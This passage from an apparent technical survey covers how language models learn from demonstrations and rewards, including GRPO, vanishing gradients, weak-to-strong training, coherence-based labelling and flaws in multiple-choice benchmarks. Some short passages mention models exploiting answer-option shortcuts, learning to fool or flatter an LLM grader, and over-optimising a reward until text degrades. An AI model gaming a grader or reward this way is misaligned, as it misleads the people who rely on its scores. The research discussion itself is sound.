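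One example has three possible answers, A, B and C, and infinitely many questions. Under the ordinary rules, A is correct for every question, and one of B or C is also correct, varying arbitrarily from question to question. Under one exceptional rule, B and C are correct for every question and A never is.

Seeing the full set of correct answers to one question is enough. If the set contains A, the learner can always answer A, and if not, it can always answer B. Proposing A once and being told whether it is correct works equally well. But a demonstrator who never shows A produces only Bs and Cs under either kind of rule, so its examples don't reveal which kind applies. If the learner then answers A, it is always wrong under the exceptional rule. If it answers B or C to a new question, it is wrong half the time under a randomly chosen ordinary rule. The best compromise is to answer A a third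 of the time, which gives an expected error of one third in both cases. More demonstrations don't help as long as nearly all future questions are new.

This class is hard because of how its rules overlap. For each question, an ordinary rule and the exceptional one have only B or only C in common, with no pattern to which. Hanneke and colleagues prove that, in general, a class is learnable from demonstrations exactly when the overlaps of up to ℓ + 1 of its rules are learnable from full sets. The number ℓ + 1 is enough because a rule accepts at most ℓ answers to a question. If a group of rules has no answer in common, then any rule in the group, together with one rule that rejects each of its answers, forms a set of at most ℓ + 1 rules that also has no answer in common.

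Even when a class is learnable, the number of demonstrations needed can grow as $\varepsilon^{-\ell}$, where $\varepsilon$ is the error and $\ell$ is the number of correct answers per question. The number of full sets of correct answers needed grows roughly as $1/\varepsilon$. For an error of 1%, ignoring constants and logarithms, learning takes about 10,000 demonstrations with two correct answers per question and a million with three, compared with about 100 full sets in either case.

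The exponent comes from the same kind of overlap. Suppose many rules still fit the demonstrations, and every possible answer to a new question is wrong under at least a share ν of them. If we draw ℓ + 1 of these rules at random, the first accepts at most ℓ answers. We can match each of those answers to a different one of the remaining ℓ rules, which rejects it with probability at least ν. The rules therefore clash, meaning they have no answer in common, with probability at least $\nu^\ell$. The probability of a clash falls only roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations. To bring ν down to ε, the learner has to reduce that probability to $\varepsilon^\ell$, which takes about $\varepsilon^{-\ell}$ demonstrations.

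Hanneke and colleagues also construct classes that really do need this many demonstrations. For ℓ = 2, take 10,000 questions arranged in 100 rows and 100 columns, each with two possible answers, 1 and 2. A coin toss for each question picks one answer that is certain to be correct. The other answer is usually correct too, but answer 1 is wrong in one hidden row and answer 2 in one hidden column, except on questions where the coin picked that answer. The demonstrator always shows the answer the coin picked, so the demonstrations contain no information about the hidden row or column. On a new question, either answer is wrong with probability 1/2 × 1/100, or 0.5%. The learner can lower its average error only by memorising the answers to individual questions, and it needs about 7,000 random demonstrations to halve that error.

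With yes-or-no feedback, the learner can keep proposing answer 1 until it gets its first "no", which takes about 200 questions on average and reveals the hidden row. It can then give answer 2 on that row and answer 1 everywhere else, which is wrong for at most one of the 10,000 questions. Full sets reveal the row equally fast.

These figures are for the worst class of a given complexity, and other classes of the same complexity need only about $1/\varepsilon$ demonstrations. Learning from yes-or-no feedback can also require a lot of it. The general bound grows in proportion to the number of possible answers, because the learner tests random ones, and random strings of text would nearly always get a "no". The theory also needs a fixed limit on the number of correct answers, which hardly suits free text. For a sentence with 850 billion acceptable translations, the bound would have an exponent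 of 850 billion, which is too large to be useful.

### Why maximising likelihood can fail

Developers usually train on demonstrations by maximising likelihood, which means making the demonstrated answers as probable as possible. Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*, show that this can fail even with only two answers, 0 and 1, and two possible rules. One rule accepts only 0, and the other accepts both answers. If the stricter rule is true, every demonstration is a 0, and a model that always answers 0 is always right. But a model that answers 0 to every training question and 1 to all others has the same likelihood, the highest possible, because likelihood depends only on the training questions. Knowing the two possible rules doesn't exclude this second model, because its answers are all correct under the lenient rule. If nearly all future questions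 are new, it will nearly always be wrong.

Joshi and colleagues also consider a much smaller set of models, one for each rule. Each model chooses evenly among the answers its rule accepts. Maximising likelihood can fail here too. Suppose the true rule accepts eleven answers and a false one accepts ten, with only one answer in common, and the demonstrator always gives that one. The false rule's model gives this answer a probability of 1/10, while the true rule's model gives it 1/11. Maximising likelihood therefore selects the false rule's model, which is right 10% of the time.

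These are also worst cases. A neural network uses the same parameters for all questions, so one trained on thousands of 0s would very probably output 0 again. But that would be due to how networks generalise, and the likelihood objective doesn't guarantee it.

Joshi and colleagues give a learner that succeeds whenever the true rule belongs to a known finite class of N rules. It starts by giving every rule a weight of 1 and then repeats four steps:

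1. It gives the answer that has the most weight behind it, counting the weights of all rules that accept the answer.
2. It sees a demonstration, which may differ from its own answer even if both are correct.
3. It sets the weight of every rule that rejects the demonstration to zero.
4. It doubles the weight of every remaining rule that rejects its own answer.

The learner makes at most $\log_2 N$ mistakes, even though it isn't told whether its answers are correct. Step 4 doubles the weight of the rules that accept the demonstration but not the learner's answer. Before doubling, these rules have no more total weight than the rules that accept the learner's answer but not the demonstration, because otherwise the learner would have given the demonstrated answer. Step 4 therefore adds no more weight than step 3 removes, so the total never exceeds its starting value of $N$. The true rule's weight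 doubles with every mistake, so after $M$ mistakes it is $2^M$, which can't exceed $N$.

For random questions, the number of demonstrations needed is therefore proportional to $\log N / \varepsilon$ and doesn't depend on how many answers are possible or correct. The learner also needs no assumptions about the demonstrator's habits. If a question has ten correct answers, a demonstrator could choose evenly among the answers in any one of 1,023 subsets, and modelling that choice for every question would take far more data than learning what counts as correct. If every answer is correct, a learner can succeed without any data, but it couldn't learn to copy a particular demonstrator's choices across infinitely many questions, however much data it had.

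The guarantee is useful only if N is small. The grid of 10,000 questions has up to $2^{10{,}000} \times 10{,}000$ possible rules, so the limit is about 10,013 mistakes, which is more than the number of questions. If the rules are the settings of a scoring network with a million 32-bit parameters, the limit is 32 million mistakes. The learner also has to track every rule and search all possible answers for the one with the most weight, which is impractical for text.

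### Giving several responses

Demonstrators also make mistakes. To do nearly as well as an imperfect demonstrator, a learner may need a number of demonstrations proportional to $1/\varepsilon^2$ instead of $1/\varepsilon$, where ε is now the shortfall it can accept. Chakraborty and Ma (2026), in *The Statistical Benefits of Multiple Responses for Learning from Demonstrations*, show that a number proportional to $1/\varepsilon$ is enough if the learner may give two or more responses and only the best one counts.

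Their explanation uses a question with two possible answers, one of them correct, and a demonstrator who gives the correct one slightly more often than the other. If the demonstrator is right 52% of the time, a learner with one response has to find out which answer is more common to come within one percentage point. That takes on the order of 10,000 demonstrations. A learner with two responses can give both answers and needs no demonstrations.

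Allowing k responses reduces the factor in the number of examples needed that depends on the number of rules from $\log N$ to $\log N / \log k$, so going from two responses to sixteen divides it by four. This further reduction can disappear if the same learner must do well under every possible rule at once, although the improvement from $1/\varepsilon^2$ to $1/\varepsilon$ remains. Both are worst-case rates for a known finite class of rules, and neither includes the work of recognising and selecting the best response.

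## Why a reward is harder to maximise over text than over labels

A model trained by reward learns from scores for its own answers instead of from demonstrations. With a short list of labels, a program can calculate exactly how any change to the model would affect the average reward. With text, it can only estimate the effect from the answers the model happens to write, and the estimate is zero if they all get the same reward.

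### From an exact sum to an estimate

Suppose a classifier gives label k the probability $p_k$, and answering k earns the reward $r_k$. The expected reward is

$$J = \sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k r_k$$

Training needs to know how J changes when the score $u_k$ rises slightly. A higher $u_k$ raises $p_k$ and lowers the other probabilities, and with the softmax function the two effects combine into

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial u_k} = p_k\,(r_k - J)$$

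Training therefore raises the score of any label whose reward is above the current average. For the classifier with probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08, if only the third label is correct and earns 1, the average reward J is 0.15 and the four slopes are −0.07, −0.05, 0.13 and −0.01. A program needs only the four rewards to compute these slopes, without random sampling.

The expected reward over text has the same form, but with a term for every possible answer:

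$$J = \sum_{R \in S} P(R \mid Q)\, r(Q, R)$$

Answers of twenty tokens alone contribute $50{,}000^{20}$ terms. The policy gradient is a way to estimate the slopes without going through them all. If ∇ denotes the slopes with respect to all the model's parameters, the derivation has four steps:

1. The parameters affect the probabilities but not the rewards, so $\nabla J = \sum_R r(Q,R)\, \nabla P(R \mid Q)$.
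2. The slope of a logarithm is the slope of the quantity divided by the quantity itself, so $\nabla P = P\, \nabla \log P$.
3. Substituting this gives $\nabla J = \sum_R P(R \mid Q)\, r(Q,R)\, \nabla \log P(R \mid Q)$, which is an average over the answers the model gives, weighted by how often it gives them.
4. The average over G sampled answers $R_1, \dots, R_G$ therefore estimates $\nabla J$:

$$\hat g = \frac{1}{G} \sum_{i=1}^{G} r(Q, R_i)\, \nabla \log P(R_i \mid Q)$$

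The log probability of an answer is the sum of its tokens' log probabilities, so every token gets the same weight. If a long solution fails because of one slip, training penalises the correct steps before it as much as the slip itself.

Subtracting a constant b, called a baseline, from every reward leaves the estimate correct on average. The probabilities always sum to 1, so their slopes sum to 0 and the terms with b cancel. But a good baseline makes the estimate less noisy. If every reward is either 10 or 11, the raw formula pushes up every answer the model samples. With a baseline of 10.5, it pushes up only the answers with a reward of 11.

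### Sixteen answers to one question

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024, takes its baseline from the samples. The model writes a group of answers to one question, and the method converts each reward $r_i$ into an advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{s}$$

Here $\bar r$ is the mean of the group's rewards and s is their standard deviation. The update then uses $A_i$ in place of the reward. (The full method also limits how far a single update can move the policy.)

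Suppose a group has sixteen answers, each given a reward of 1 if correct and 0 if wrong. If four are correct, each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong answer has an advantage of −0.58. If only one is correct, its advantage is 3.87 and each of the others has −0.26. If all or none are correct, every reward equals the mean, so the question contributes nothing to the update.

A group is therefore useful only if it contains both successes and failures. If each answer is correct with probability p, the chance of this is $1 - p^{16} - (1-p)^{16}$.

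| Probability of a correct answer | Groups with both successes and failures | Answers sampled per useful group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 99% | 16 |
| 0.05 | 56% | 29 |
| 0.01 | 15% | 108 |
| 0.001 | 1.6% | 1,008 |
| 0.999 | 1.6% | 1,008 |

The last row is harmless because the model has almost nothing left to learn. At a success rate of 0.001, more than 98% of the groups are wasted. Larger groups don't avoid this waste, since it takes 693 answers to have an even chance of at least one success.

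The size of the answer space matters only indirectly, through the chance of being right at the start of training. A classifier that starts with equal probabilities on four labels has a 0.25 chance of being right, while a language model's chance can start as low as one in a million, or lower.

### Partial credit

A reward with intermediate values can make a group of answers useful for training even if all of them are wrong. If a wrong answer about the girder gets 0.4 and one about a lorry gets 0.1, training shifts probability towards answers about the girder, and the model may then mention the crack more often.

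The risk is that partial credit favours the wrong answers. Suppose the reward is the share of the reference answer's eight words that appear in the response, and a group consists of four responses to the bridge question:

| Response | Correct? | Advantage with a 0/1 reward | Share of reference words | Advantage with this share as reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its biggest steel beam had begun to split. | Yes | 0.58 | 0 | −0.97 |
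| A flood had washed out the riverbed under one pier. | Yes | 0.58 | 0.125 | −0.65 |
| An inspection turned up a crack in the main girder. | Yes | 0.58 | 0.375 | 0 |
| Inspectors found that the main girder was not cracked. | No | −1.73 | 1 | 1.62 |

With partial credit, training makes only the one wrong response more probable. Dividing by s can also magnify meaningless differences. If sixteen equally bad answers get rewards between 0.301 and 0.304, their advantages are about as large as those in the table.

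Credit for correct formatting is safer. *PRL* (Batorski, Kosmala and Swoboda, 2025) used GRPO to train a language model to write prompts for a second language model, which stays unchanged. For each example in a classification task, a prompt gets 1 point if the second model outputs a permitted label and another if the label is right. Once every prompt in a group produces permitted labels, they all get the same formatting credit, which GRPO cancels out by subtracting the group's mean reward. A prompt's reward is also averaged over many examples, so prompts that produce 71% and 74% correct labels get different rewards even though each label is either right or wrong.

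### When the reward barely varies

Rare success would slow training even if the slopes were exact. Suppose the correct label has probability p and gets a reward of 1, while the other labels get 0. The slope of the expected reward with respect to the correct label's score is then p(1 − p), which is 0.19 when p is 0.25 and about 0.001 when p is 0.001. Supervised training instead raises the logarithm of the correct label's probability. Its slope with respect to the same score is 1 − p, which is 0.999 in the second case and grows as the correct label becomes less likely.

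The problem isn't limited to low rewards. If we add up the sizes of all K slopes, we get

$$\sum_{k} p_k\,|r_k - J|$$

This is the average distance between the reward and its mean, which can't exceed the standard deviation. If nearly all the probability is on labels with a reward of 0.8, the slopes are close to zero even though another label would earn 1.

Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved a similar bound for text. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, then

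$$\|\nabla J\| \;\leq\; 6\,L\,\gamma\,\sigma^{2/3}$$

where L is the number of tokens in an answer, γ is the most that a small change in the parameters can change the token scores, and σ is the standard deviation of the reward over the model's answers to the question. They proved that gradients also vanish under PPO, the older reinforcement learning method that Ramamurthy and colleagues used as their standard of comparison. GRPO's division by s offsets part of the effect. For a correct answer with probability 0.001 and groups of sixteen, it makes the average push about four times as large. But it can't help a group without a success.

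Razin and colleagues measured how common the problem is in seven text-generation datasets, using two small pretrained models, GPT-2 and T5-base. For each input, they estimated the mean and standard deviation of the reward from ten generated answers. In three datasets, many inputs had a low mean reward and almost no variation between answers. The tasks in these datasets, such as describing a table in one sentence, differed greatly from the pretraining text, and the models often continued the input instead of doing the task.

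Training by reward had little effect on inputs whose rewards varied little at the start. On NarrativeQA, which asks questions about stories, the correlation between the initial standard deviation of an input's reward and the later change in that reward was 0.48 with PPO and 0.05 with supervised training. PPO fell further behind supervised training on datasets with more of these low-variation inputs.

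Either vanishing gradients or poor sampling could explain these results, since a model that never samples a good answer can't learn from one. Razin and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with labels, using two image datasets and one dataset of sentence pairs. They first trained each model to spread its probability over several randomly chosen labels for each example. They then set a reward of 1 for a single correct label per example and −1 for every other label. They computed the exact gradient from the rewards for all the labels, so there was no sampling error. Training by reward was still very slow on examples whose correct label the model had learned not to give, while supervised training learned them quickly.

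This is strong evidence that the difficulty doesn't require a large answer space. Razin and colleagues also analysed a simple linear model, in which learning the correct label by reward takes time proportional to at least $1/\sigma^2$, while supervised training needs only about $\ln(1/\sigma)$. With rewards of 1 and −1 and a correct label at probability 0.001, σ is 0.063. Ignoring constants, that means 250 steps for learning by reward and 3 for supervised training. If the probability is one in a million, the figures are 250,000 and 6.

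Raising the learning rate, adding a bonus for varied output and rescaling the token scores to flatten the distribution all failed to help. A higher learning rate enlarges the updates from all inputs, so inputs whose rewards don't vary still contribute almost nothing. The other two methods spread probability over more texts, but almost none of the added texts are good answers. A short round of supervised training before PPO worked much better. On NarrativeQA, 40% of the usual supervised steps on only 1% of the labelled inputs let PPO reach 96% of the reward it reached after full supervised training. The experiments used small models and no rewards learned from human preferences, so the size of the effect may differ in current systems.

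Too much supervised training can also remove variation from a model's answers. Hashimoto and Raman (2022), in *GROOT*, trained models to write a sentence with its parts labelled, such as the brand and price in a shopping query. After supervised training, the models nearly always gave the correct answer on training examples, and their other candidates were poor. Training on comparisons between these candidates often lowered the reward. Hashimoto and Raman instead used the known answer to correct some of a candidate's mistakes, and trained the model to prefer the corrected version. This supplied better answers that the model would rarely have sampled itself.

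### Early attempts with text

Early work on reinforcement learning for text mainly rewarded similarity to a reference, measured for example by BLEU, which counts shared word sequences. The strictest such reward is 1 for an exact copy of a demonstration and 0 for anything else. Pang and He (2020), in *Text Generation by Learning from Demonstrations*, tested this reward without sampling. A policy that effectively chooses among a billion twenty-token texts would produce a typical one about once in 60 million groups of sixteen samples. The number of possible wordings matters a great deal here because the reward accepts only one. A reward that accepted every paraphrase would be earned more often, since the paraphrases' probabilities add up.

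Pang and He avoided the problem by training only on the demonstrations, all of which earn the reward by definition. Their method weights each token by the probability that the model already gives it, so training concentrates on the demonstrations closest to what the model would write. In generating questions about a passage, this method scored 15.0 BLEU, compared with 14.2 for ordinary supervised training. A version with partial credit, which rewarded each token by its probability under a supervised model, scored 16.1.

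They argued that sampling had little to offer because no available reward reliably measured the quality of texts that differed from the reference. They also cited studies of translation by Wu and colleagues (2018) and Choshen and colleagues (2020), which left it unclear whether reinforcement learning helped at all. A policy trained from scratch tended to produce gibberish that earned zero reward. Starting from a supervised model avoided this, but often improved on that model only slightly.

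Ramamurthy and colleagues attributed the difficulty to the number of possible tokens and built a software library, RL4LMs, to test remedies. Their method excludes improbable tokens, using a periodically updated copy of the policy to choose which ones to keep. This has a limited effect on rare successes. If the method keeps 90% of the probability at each token, a twenty-token answer can become at most $(1/0.9)^{20}$, or 8.2, times as probable. This would raise a probability of 0.001 to 0.008 and the share of useful groups from 1.6% to 12%. But if the correct answer contains even one excluded token, the policy can't produce it.

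Their other results were more encouraging for reinforcement learning. Training with a learned reward did better than supervised training on five times as much data, and a 220-million-parameter model trained with both methods outperformed a 3-billion-parameter supervised model. Without a penalty for moving away from the starting model, high rewards were easy to reach, but the text became less fluent, an early sign of overoptimisation.

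### What better starting models changed

Stronger pretrained models put more probability on correct answers before any training on rewards. The base version of Olmo 3 averaged a 56% success rate on school mathematics problems. If every problem had that rate, almost all groups of sixteen would be useful, but the average includes problems that the model almost never solves. Vocabulary size doesn't explain the change, because vocabularies have grown. The Qwen2.5 models that Batorski and colleagues used have a vocabulary of about 150,000 tokens, three times the size of GPT-2's.

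Batorski and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model for 48 hours on two graphics processors. Its prompts averaged 82.1% accuracy on seven classification datasets, compared with 75.6% for one set of human-written instructions and 81.1% for the best competing method. During training, the model began to put invented examples into its prompts, although it was not specifically rewarded for doing so. The 82.1% depends partly on a final step that picks the best prompt using separate data. Without that step, the average was 79.5%, below the best competing method.

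*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) cites work from the same year in which pretrained models, given enough attempts at each question, solved at least as many problems as versions further trained by reward. This suggests that training by reward had mainly made the models more likely to give answers they could already produce. We would expect the same from the table of groups, because training can reinforce a successful answer only if the model samples it.

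### Weak-to-strong training

Some methods that work with labels require a list of every possible label, and a better starting model is not enough to extend these methods to text. One is weak-to-strong training, which researchers at OpenAI proposed in 2023 to study how people might supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. A weak model labels some examples, and a stronger model learns from those labels. The labels can be soft, meaning the weak model passes on its probability for each option, such as 0.7 for "correct" and 0.3 for "incorrect".

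A soft label for a whole answer would be a distribution over all texts. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong from Text Classification to Generation*, instead built one for each token. The two models may split words differently, so their method uses words as a common unit:

1. It multiplies the weak model's probabilities for the tokens in a word to get the word's probability.
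2. It divides this probability among the strong model's tokens for the same word, so that their product stays the same. The tokens at positions where the strong model is more confident get the higher probabilities. For example, a word with probability 0.5 might become two tokens with probabilities of 0.77 and 0.65.
3. It fills in the rest of the vocabulary at each position with the strong model's own predictions, rescaled so that the total is 1.

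With labels, the weak model provides its confidence in every option, but with text this procedure provides only the weak model's confidence in the words it chose, and the strong model supplies the alternatives.

Cui and colleagues trained a strong model on a weak model's labels and measured how much of the gap between the weak model and a strong model trained on true labels this recovered. With a single weak teacher, the strong model recovered 42% to 60% of the gap in judging whether answers to science questions were correct. It recovered −7% to 40% in extracting details such as restaurant names from spoken requests, a task where the model writes its answer as text. A negative figure means the strong model ended up worse than its teacher. With five teachers and a method that estimates the distribution of their labels, the figures rose to 83% for judging answers and 67% for extracting details.

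The comparison probably exaggerates the disadvantage of text. The classification and text generation experiments used different tasks, strong models and accuracy measures. The gap was also much smaller for text, so one percentage point of accuracy was 10% to 15% of the gap, compared with about 5% or 6% in classification.

A further round of training raised the text figure from 67% to 71%. The strong model wrote several answers, the weak models scored them, and training made the highest-scoring answer more probable relative to the lowest. This step only required the weak models to compare a few finished texts.

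### Internal Coherence Maximization

Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), the method that Wen and colleagues introduced, needs no teacher. It looks for a set of labels that fit together, using a pretrained model to decide how well they fit. If $x_i$ is an example, $y_i$ its label and D the whole labelled set, the score is

$$U(D) = \alpha \sum_i \log P\big(y_i \mid x_i,\; D \setminus (x_i, y_i)\big) \;-\; I(D)$$

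The sum measures how well the model can predict each label from all the others. I(D) counts contradictions, such as two different answers to one sum both marked "true", and α sets the balance between the two parts. The search works as follows:

1. It gives random labels to a few examples, typically eight.
2. It picks another example and gives it the label that the model considers most probable in view of the existing labels.
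3. It resolves contradictions by trying the consistent combinations of labels for the examples involved.
4. It keeps the change if the score rises. If the score falls, it keeps the change with a probability that shrinks with the size of the fall and as the search goes on.

With 2,560 true-or-false claims there are $2^{2{,}560}$ possible sets of labels, but each step of ICM compares only a few options. Models fine-tuned on ICM's labels judged solutions to school mathematics problems correctly 77.0% of the time, compared with 78.1% for models trained on true labels. ICM can find only concepts that the model already associates with the task. When Wen and colleagues secretly defined the better poem as the one that mentioned the sun, ICM did no better than guessing.

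If the labels were free text, step 2 could no longer compare every label, and step 3 could no longer list the consistent combinations. Contradictions would be harder to detect, because two different answers can both be true, like the crack and the flood. Rewarding predictability would also favour stock phrases. Even with two labels, searches without the check for contradictions sometimes gave every example the same label, and almost always did so when the task was to compare two responses. A search over text could similarly answer every question with "It depends on the circumstances".

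Wen and colleagues avoided these problems by having ICM label only which of two responses was better, for 5,000 pairs. They trained a preference model on these labels and used it as the reward for an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. A second assistant learned from a preference model trained on human labels. A third preference model scored the two assistants equally on average, with the ICM version ahead on chat and safety but behind on mathematics and code.

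Mahbub, Pei and Feng (2026), in *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*, also turned text back into labels. They took existing answers to politically sensitive questions and had ICM mark each one as representative of a political group or not. A model then wrote new answers, using those marked as representative as examples. A language model rated how well the new answers represented the group from 0 to 5, and the average was 4.29 with ICM's labels and 4.44 with human ones. Equally accurate labels that were less consistent with each other gave lower scores, though the difference was smaller than on survey questions with fixed options, where it was about eight percentage points.

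*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that searches over free-text answers. It starts with an answer to every question and repeatedly replaces some of the answers. The model writes each replacement with other current answers in its prompt. This is a form of Gibbs sampling, a standard technique for drawing from distributions too large to list, and it replaces the step of comparing every possible label.

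One test of the method used a 1-billion-parameter model and sets of 100 school mathematics problems. In the best setting, accuracy rose from 24.9% to 35.6% after 40 rounds, and from roughly 30% to 40% on separate test questions. The answers contained free-text reasoning but ended in a number, so the experiment doesn't show whether the method works when the final answer is also open-ended.

The search was also unstable. In early runs, the answers sometimes narrowed to a small range, so Qiu and colleagues drew half of the new answers from the model's original distribution. Even then, the best round of each run averaged 45.9%, ten points above the final result, and that round could be identified only by using the correct answers. After many rounds, the text sometimes became unnatural to readers while still scoring well on automatic tests.

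## Restricting answers so that they can be checked exactly

Developers can avoid scoring free text by limiting the answers, as a multiple-choice test does, or by limiting the questions to those whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems and programming tasks. Either way the score is exact, though it may not measure what the developers want to know.

### Choosing an answer without the question

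In a multiple-choice test, the model only has to tell the correct answer from the wrong ones, and it may not need the question to do so. To measure how well the correct answer can be identified from the options alone, Chandak and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, to pick the correct option without seeing the question. They then tested it on sets of options it had not trained on.

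| Test | Chance | Accuracy from options alone | Corrected for guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA v2 (common misconceptions) | 50% | 83% | 66% |
| GoldenSwag (how a text continues) | 25% | 93% | 91% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 25% | 39% | 19% |
| MMLU-Pro (harder version of MMLU) | 10% | 41% | 34% |
| SuperGPQA (graduate-level knowledge) | 10% | 34% | 27% |
| MMMU-Pro (questions about images) | 10% | 51% | 46% |

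The last column corrects for guessing, so that tests with different numbers of options can be compared. If a is the model's accuracy and c is the accuracy expected from random guessing, the corrected figure is (a − c)/(1 − c). A model that answered this share of the questions correctly without guessing, and picked at random on the rest, would have an accuracy of a on average.

Some clues to the correct option are easy to see. In a biology question from MMLU-Pro, the correct option lists six cell components and is much longer than the other nine. In a question about entropy, nine options end in the unit "J/K" and the correct one is just "0".

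Removing such clues is difficult. In the original TruthfulQA, a model could often find the correct option by looking for the odd one out among four. The second version has only two options per question, but Qwen3-4B still reached 83% from the options alone. The same method scored 87% on HellaSwag and six points higher on GoldenSwag, a cleaned-up subset of it. Adding options can also make the problem worse. MMLU-Pro used GPT-4 Turbo to expand MMLU's four options to ten, which lowered chance accuracy from 25% to 10% but slightly raised accuracy from the options alone.

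These results show that shortcuts exist, but a model that can see the question may not use them. Without special training, Qwen3-4B scored only 23% on MMLU-Pro's options. Google's Gemma 3 27B got the entropy question wrong even when it was shown the options. The question asks for the total change in entropy when a gas expands reversibly at constant temperature, which is zero because the surroundings lose as much entropy as the gas gains. Gemma calculated only the gas's change, 2.88 J/K, and chose the nearest option, 3.2 J/K, over the conspicuous "0".

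*BenchMarker* (2026) provides more evidence that shortcuts may matter less than the table suggests. It compares ten models' accuracy on flawed and unflawed questions and finds no consistent advantage on questions with shortcuts. Models did better on questions that had leaked onto the internet and worse on those that broke two or more rules of good question writing. But the comparison covers only models that had finished training. If developers use multiple-choice questions as the reward in GRPO training, GRPO reinforces any answer that scores above its group's average, including one the model reached by a shortcut.

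### Removing the options

Chandak and colleagues also gave models the questions from GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro without options. They then used a language model to check whether each answer meant the same as the correct option. This method agreed with human graders much better than multiple choice did. On the GPQA-Diamond questions that people considered suitable for this format, accuracy fell by over 20% across the models, and the best models scored 60%. Models can therefore still have plenty of room to improve on a test that looks nearly solved in multiple-choice form.

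Shortcuts may not explain the whole fall, because options also help a model that is trying to solve the problem. Chandak and colleagues found that models usually begin a multiple-choice question by working out their own answer. If it isn't among the options, they try again or consider each option in turn. The options therefore let them detect a mistake that they might miss when answering in free text.

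Scores did not fall uniformly when the answer options were removed, so the ranking of models changed. GPT-4.1 nano, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku rose in the ranking. R1-Distill Llama 70B and Gemma 3 27B fell considerably on MMLU-Pro, as did WizardLM 2 and Llama 4 Scout on GPQA-Diamond. Chandak and colleagues suggest that the models that rose benefited from their developers' focus on chat, where users rarely provide options. A developer who chose a chat model by its multiple-choice score might therefore choose the wrong one.

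### The case for multiple choice

In *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?*, Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber (2025) criticise multiple-choice testing but don't want to abandon it. They argue that having people or models judge free-text answers is hard to extend to every subject, and that the verdicts are subjective, difficult to reproduce and easy to manipulate. A multiple-choice answer is a single letter, so a model can't use it to flatter a grader or hide a mistake in confident prose. Chandak and colleagues accept this point and suggest publishing multiple-choice scores alongside scores from a language model used as a grader. If a model did well only with the grader, readers would have reason to suspect that the model had learned to fool the grader.

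The format is less reproducible than it seems, because modern models usually write out their reasoning before they choose, so a program has to find the chosen letter in the text. *Right Answer, Wrong Score* (Molfese, Moroni and colleagues, 2025) compared three ways of finding the letter with human annotators' readings, using eight models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. The table gives Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement corrected for chance.

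| Method | Model told to answer in a fixed format | No instructions about format | Model told to reason first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for phrases such as "The answer is C" | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.84 |
| Most probable letter as the first token | 0.94 | 0.75 | Not applicable |
| Language model trained to find the answer | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| Second human annotator | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

Requiring a fixed format nearly solves the problem of extracting answers, but it leaves models less room to reason. When a trained model extracted the answers, average accuracy on a corrected version of MMLU was 58.0% with the fixed format and 60.3% with reasoning. When a program searched for set phrases instead, reasoning seemed to hurt accuracy. The figure with reasoning was only 57.6%, because the search found no answer in 8.2% of the responses.

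Balepur and colleagues also object that multiple-choice questions test the wrong skill. They estimate that at most 7.2% of requests in a collection of ChatGPT conversations asked the model to evaluate or compare given answers, whereas 71% of the tasks in OpenAI's report on GPT-4 were multiple choice. The format also requires a single best answer, which many questions don't have. When people rated the options in a set of common-sense questions, they rated an option marked as wrong the most plausible more than 20% of the time.

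Their proposed reforms come mostly from educational testing:

- **Constructed response.** The model gives a short answer without seeing any options.
- **Explained answers.** The model picks an option and justifies it. A grader can then detect a lucky guess or give partial credit for a good argument.
- **Writing rubrics.** Authors check each question against a list of rules, for example that it has exactly one correct option and that its wording is unambiguous.
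- **Negative marking.** A wrong answer costs points, and the model may decline to answer.
- **Contrast sets.** Two questions share the same options but have different correct answers. The bridge options could also go with "Why did the bridge need a new railing?", to which the answer is B.
- **Item response theory.** A statistical model estimates the difficulty of each question and how well it separates strong models from weak ones.

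Negative marking offsets blind guessing but doesn't prevent shortcuts. With K options, the usual penalty for a wrong answer is 1/(K − 1) points. A random guess then gains 1/K points on average and loses the same amount, so its expected score is zero. A model's average score under this penalty equals the corrected figure in the table of choice-only results, so Qwen3-4B would still have scored 0.19 on MMLU and 0.34 on MMLU-Pro without seeing the questions. Contrast sets are better at catching shortcuts, because a model that ignores the question gives the same answer to both members of a pair and gets at least one wrong.

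Item response theory can detect flawed questions. In a common version, the probability that a model with ability θ answers a question correctly is

$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(\theta - b)}}$$

where b is the question's difficulty and a its discrimination. If b is 1 and a is 2, a model with ability 0 succeeds 12% of the time and one with ability 2 succeeds 88% of the time. A negative a means that stronger models do worse, which usually indicates a wrong answer key or a badly worded question. The plain success rate can't show this, because a question that only the best model solves has the same success rate as one that only the worst model solves.

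*BenchMarker* suggests starting with the writing of the questions, since writing errors are common and lower accuracy.

### Mathematical answers

A checker can accept free text if the part it scores follows strict rules. For a mathematics problem, a program such as Math-Verify finds the final answer in the response, converts it into a symbolic expression and compares it with the reference answer. If the reference is √2/2 and the response ends in 1/√2, the program can subtract one from the other and simplify the difference to zero. If it can't simplify the difference, it can calculate both expressions to many decimal places and compare the results.

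A pass guarantees that the final answer has the same value as the reference, provided that the program read both correctly. The reasoning may still be wrong. For example, someone who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out both sixes gets the correct answer, 1/4, by an invalid method. The reference answer may also be wrong, in which case the check rewards answers that repeat the mistake.

A failure is also inconclusive, because the response may contain the right answer in a form that the program can't read, such as "a quarter of the total". Daniel Richardson proved in 1968 that no algorithm can always decide whether two formulas are equal, even if they contain only basic functions such as sines, exponentials and absolute values, so no program can handle every case. This limit hardly matters for the short numbers and fractions that end most school problems.

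### Unit tests for code

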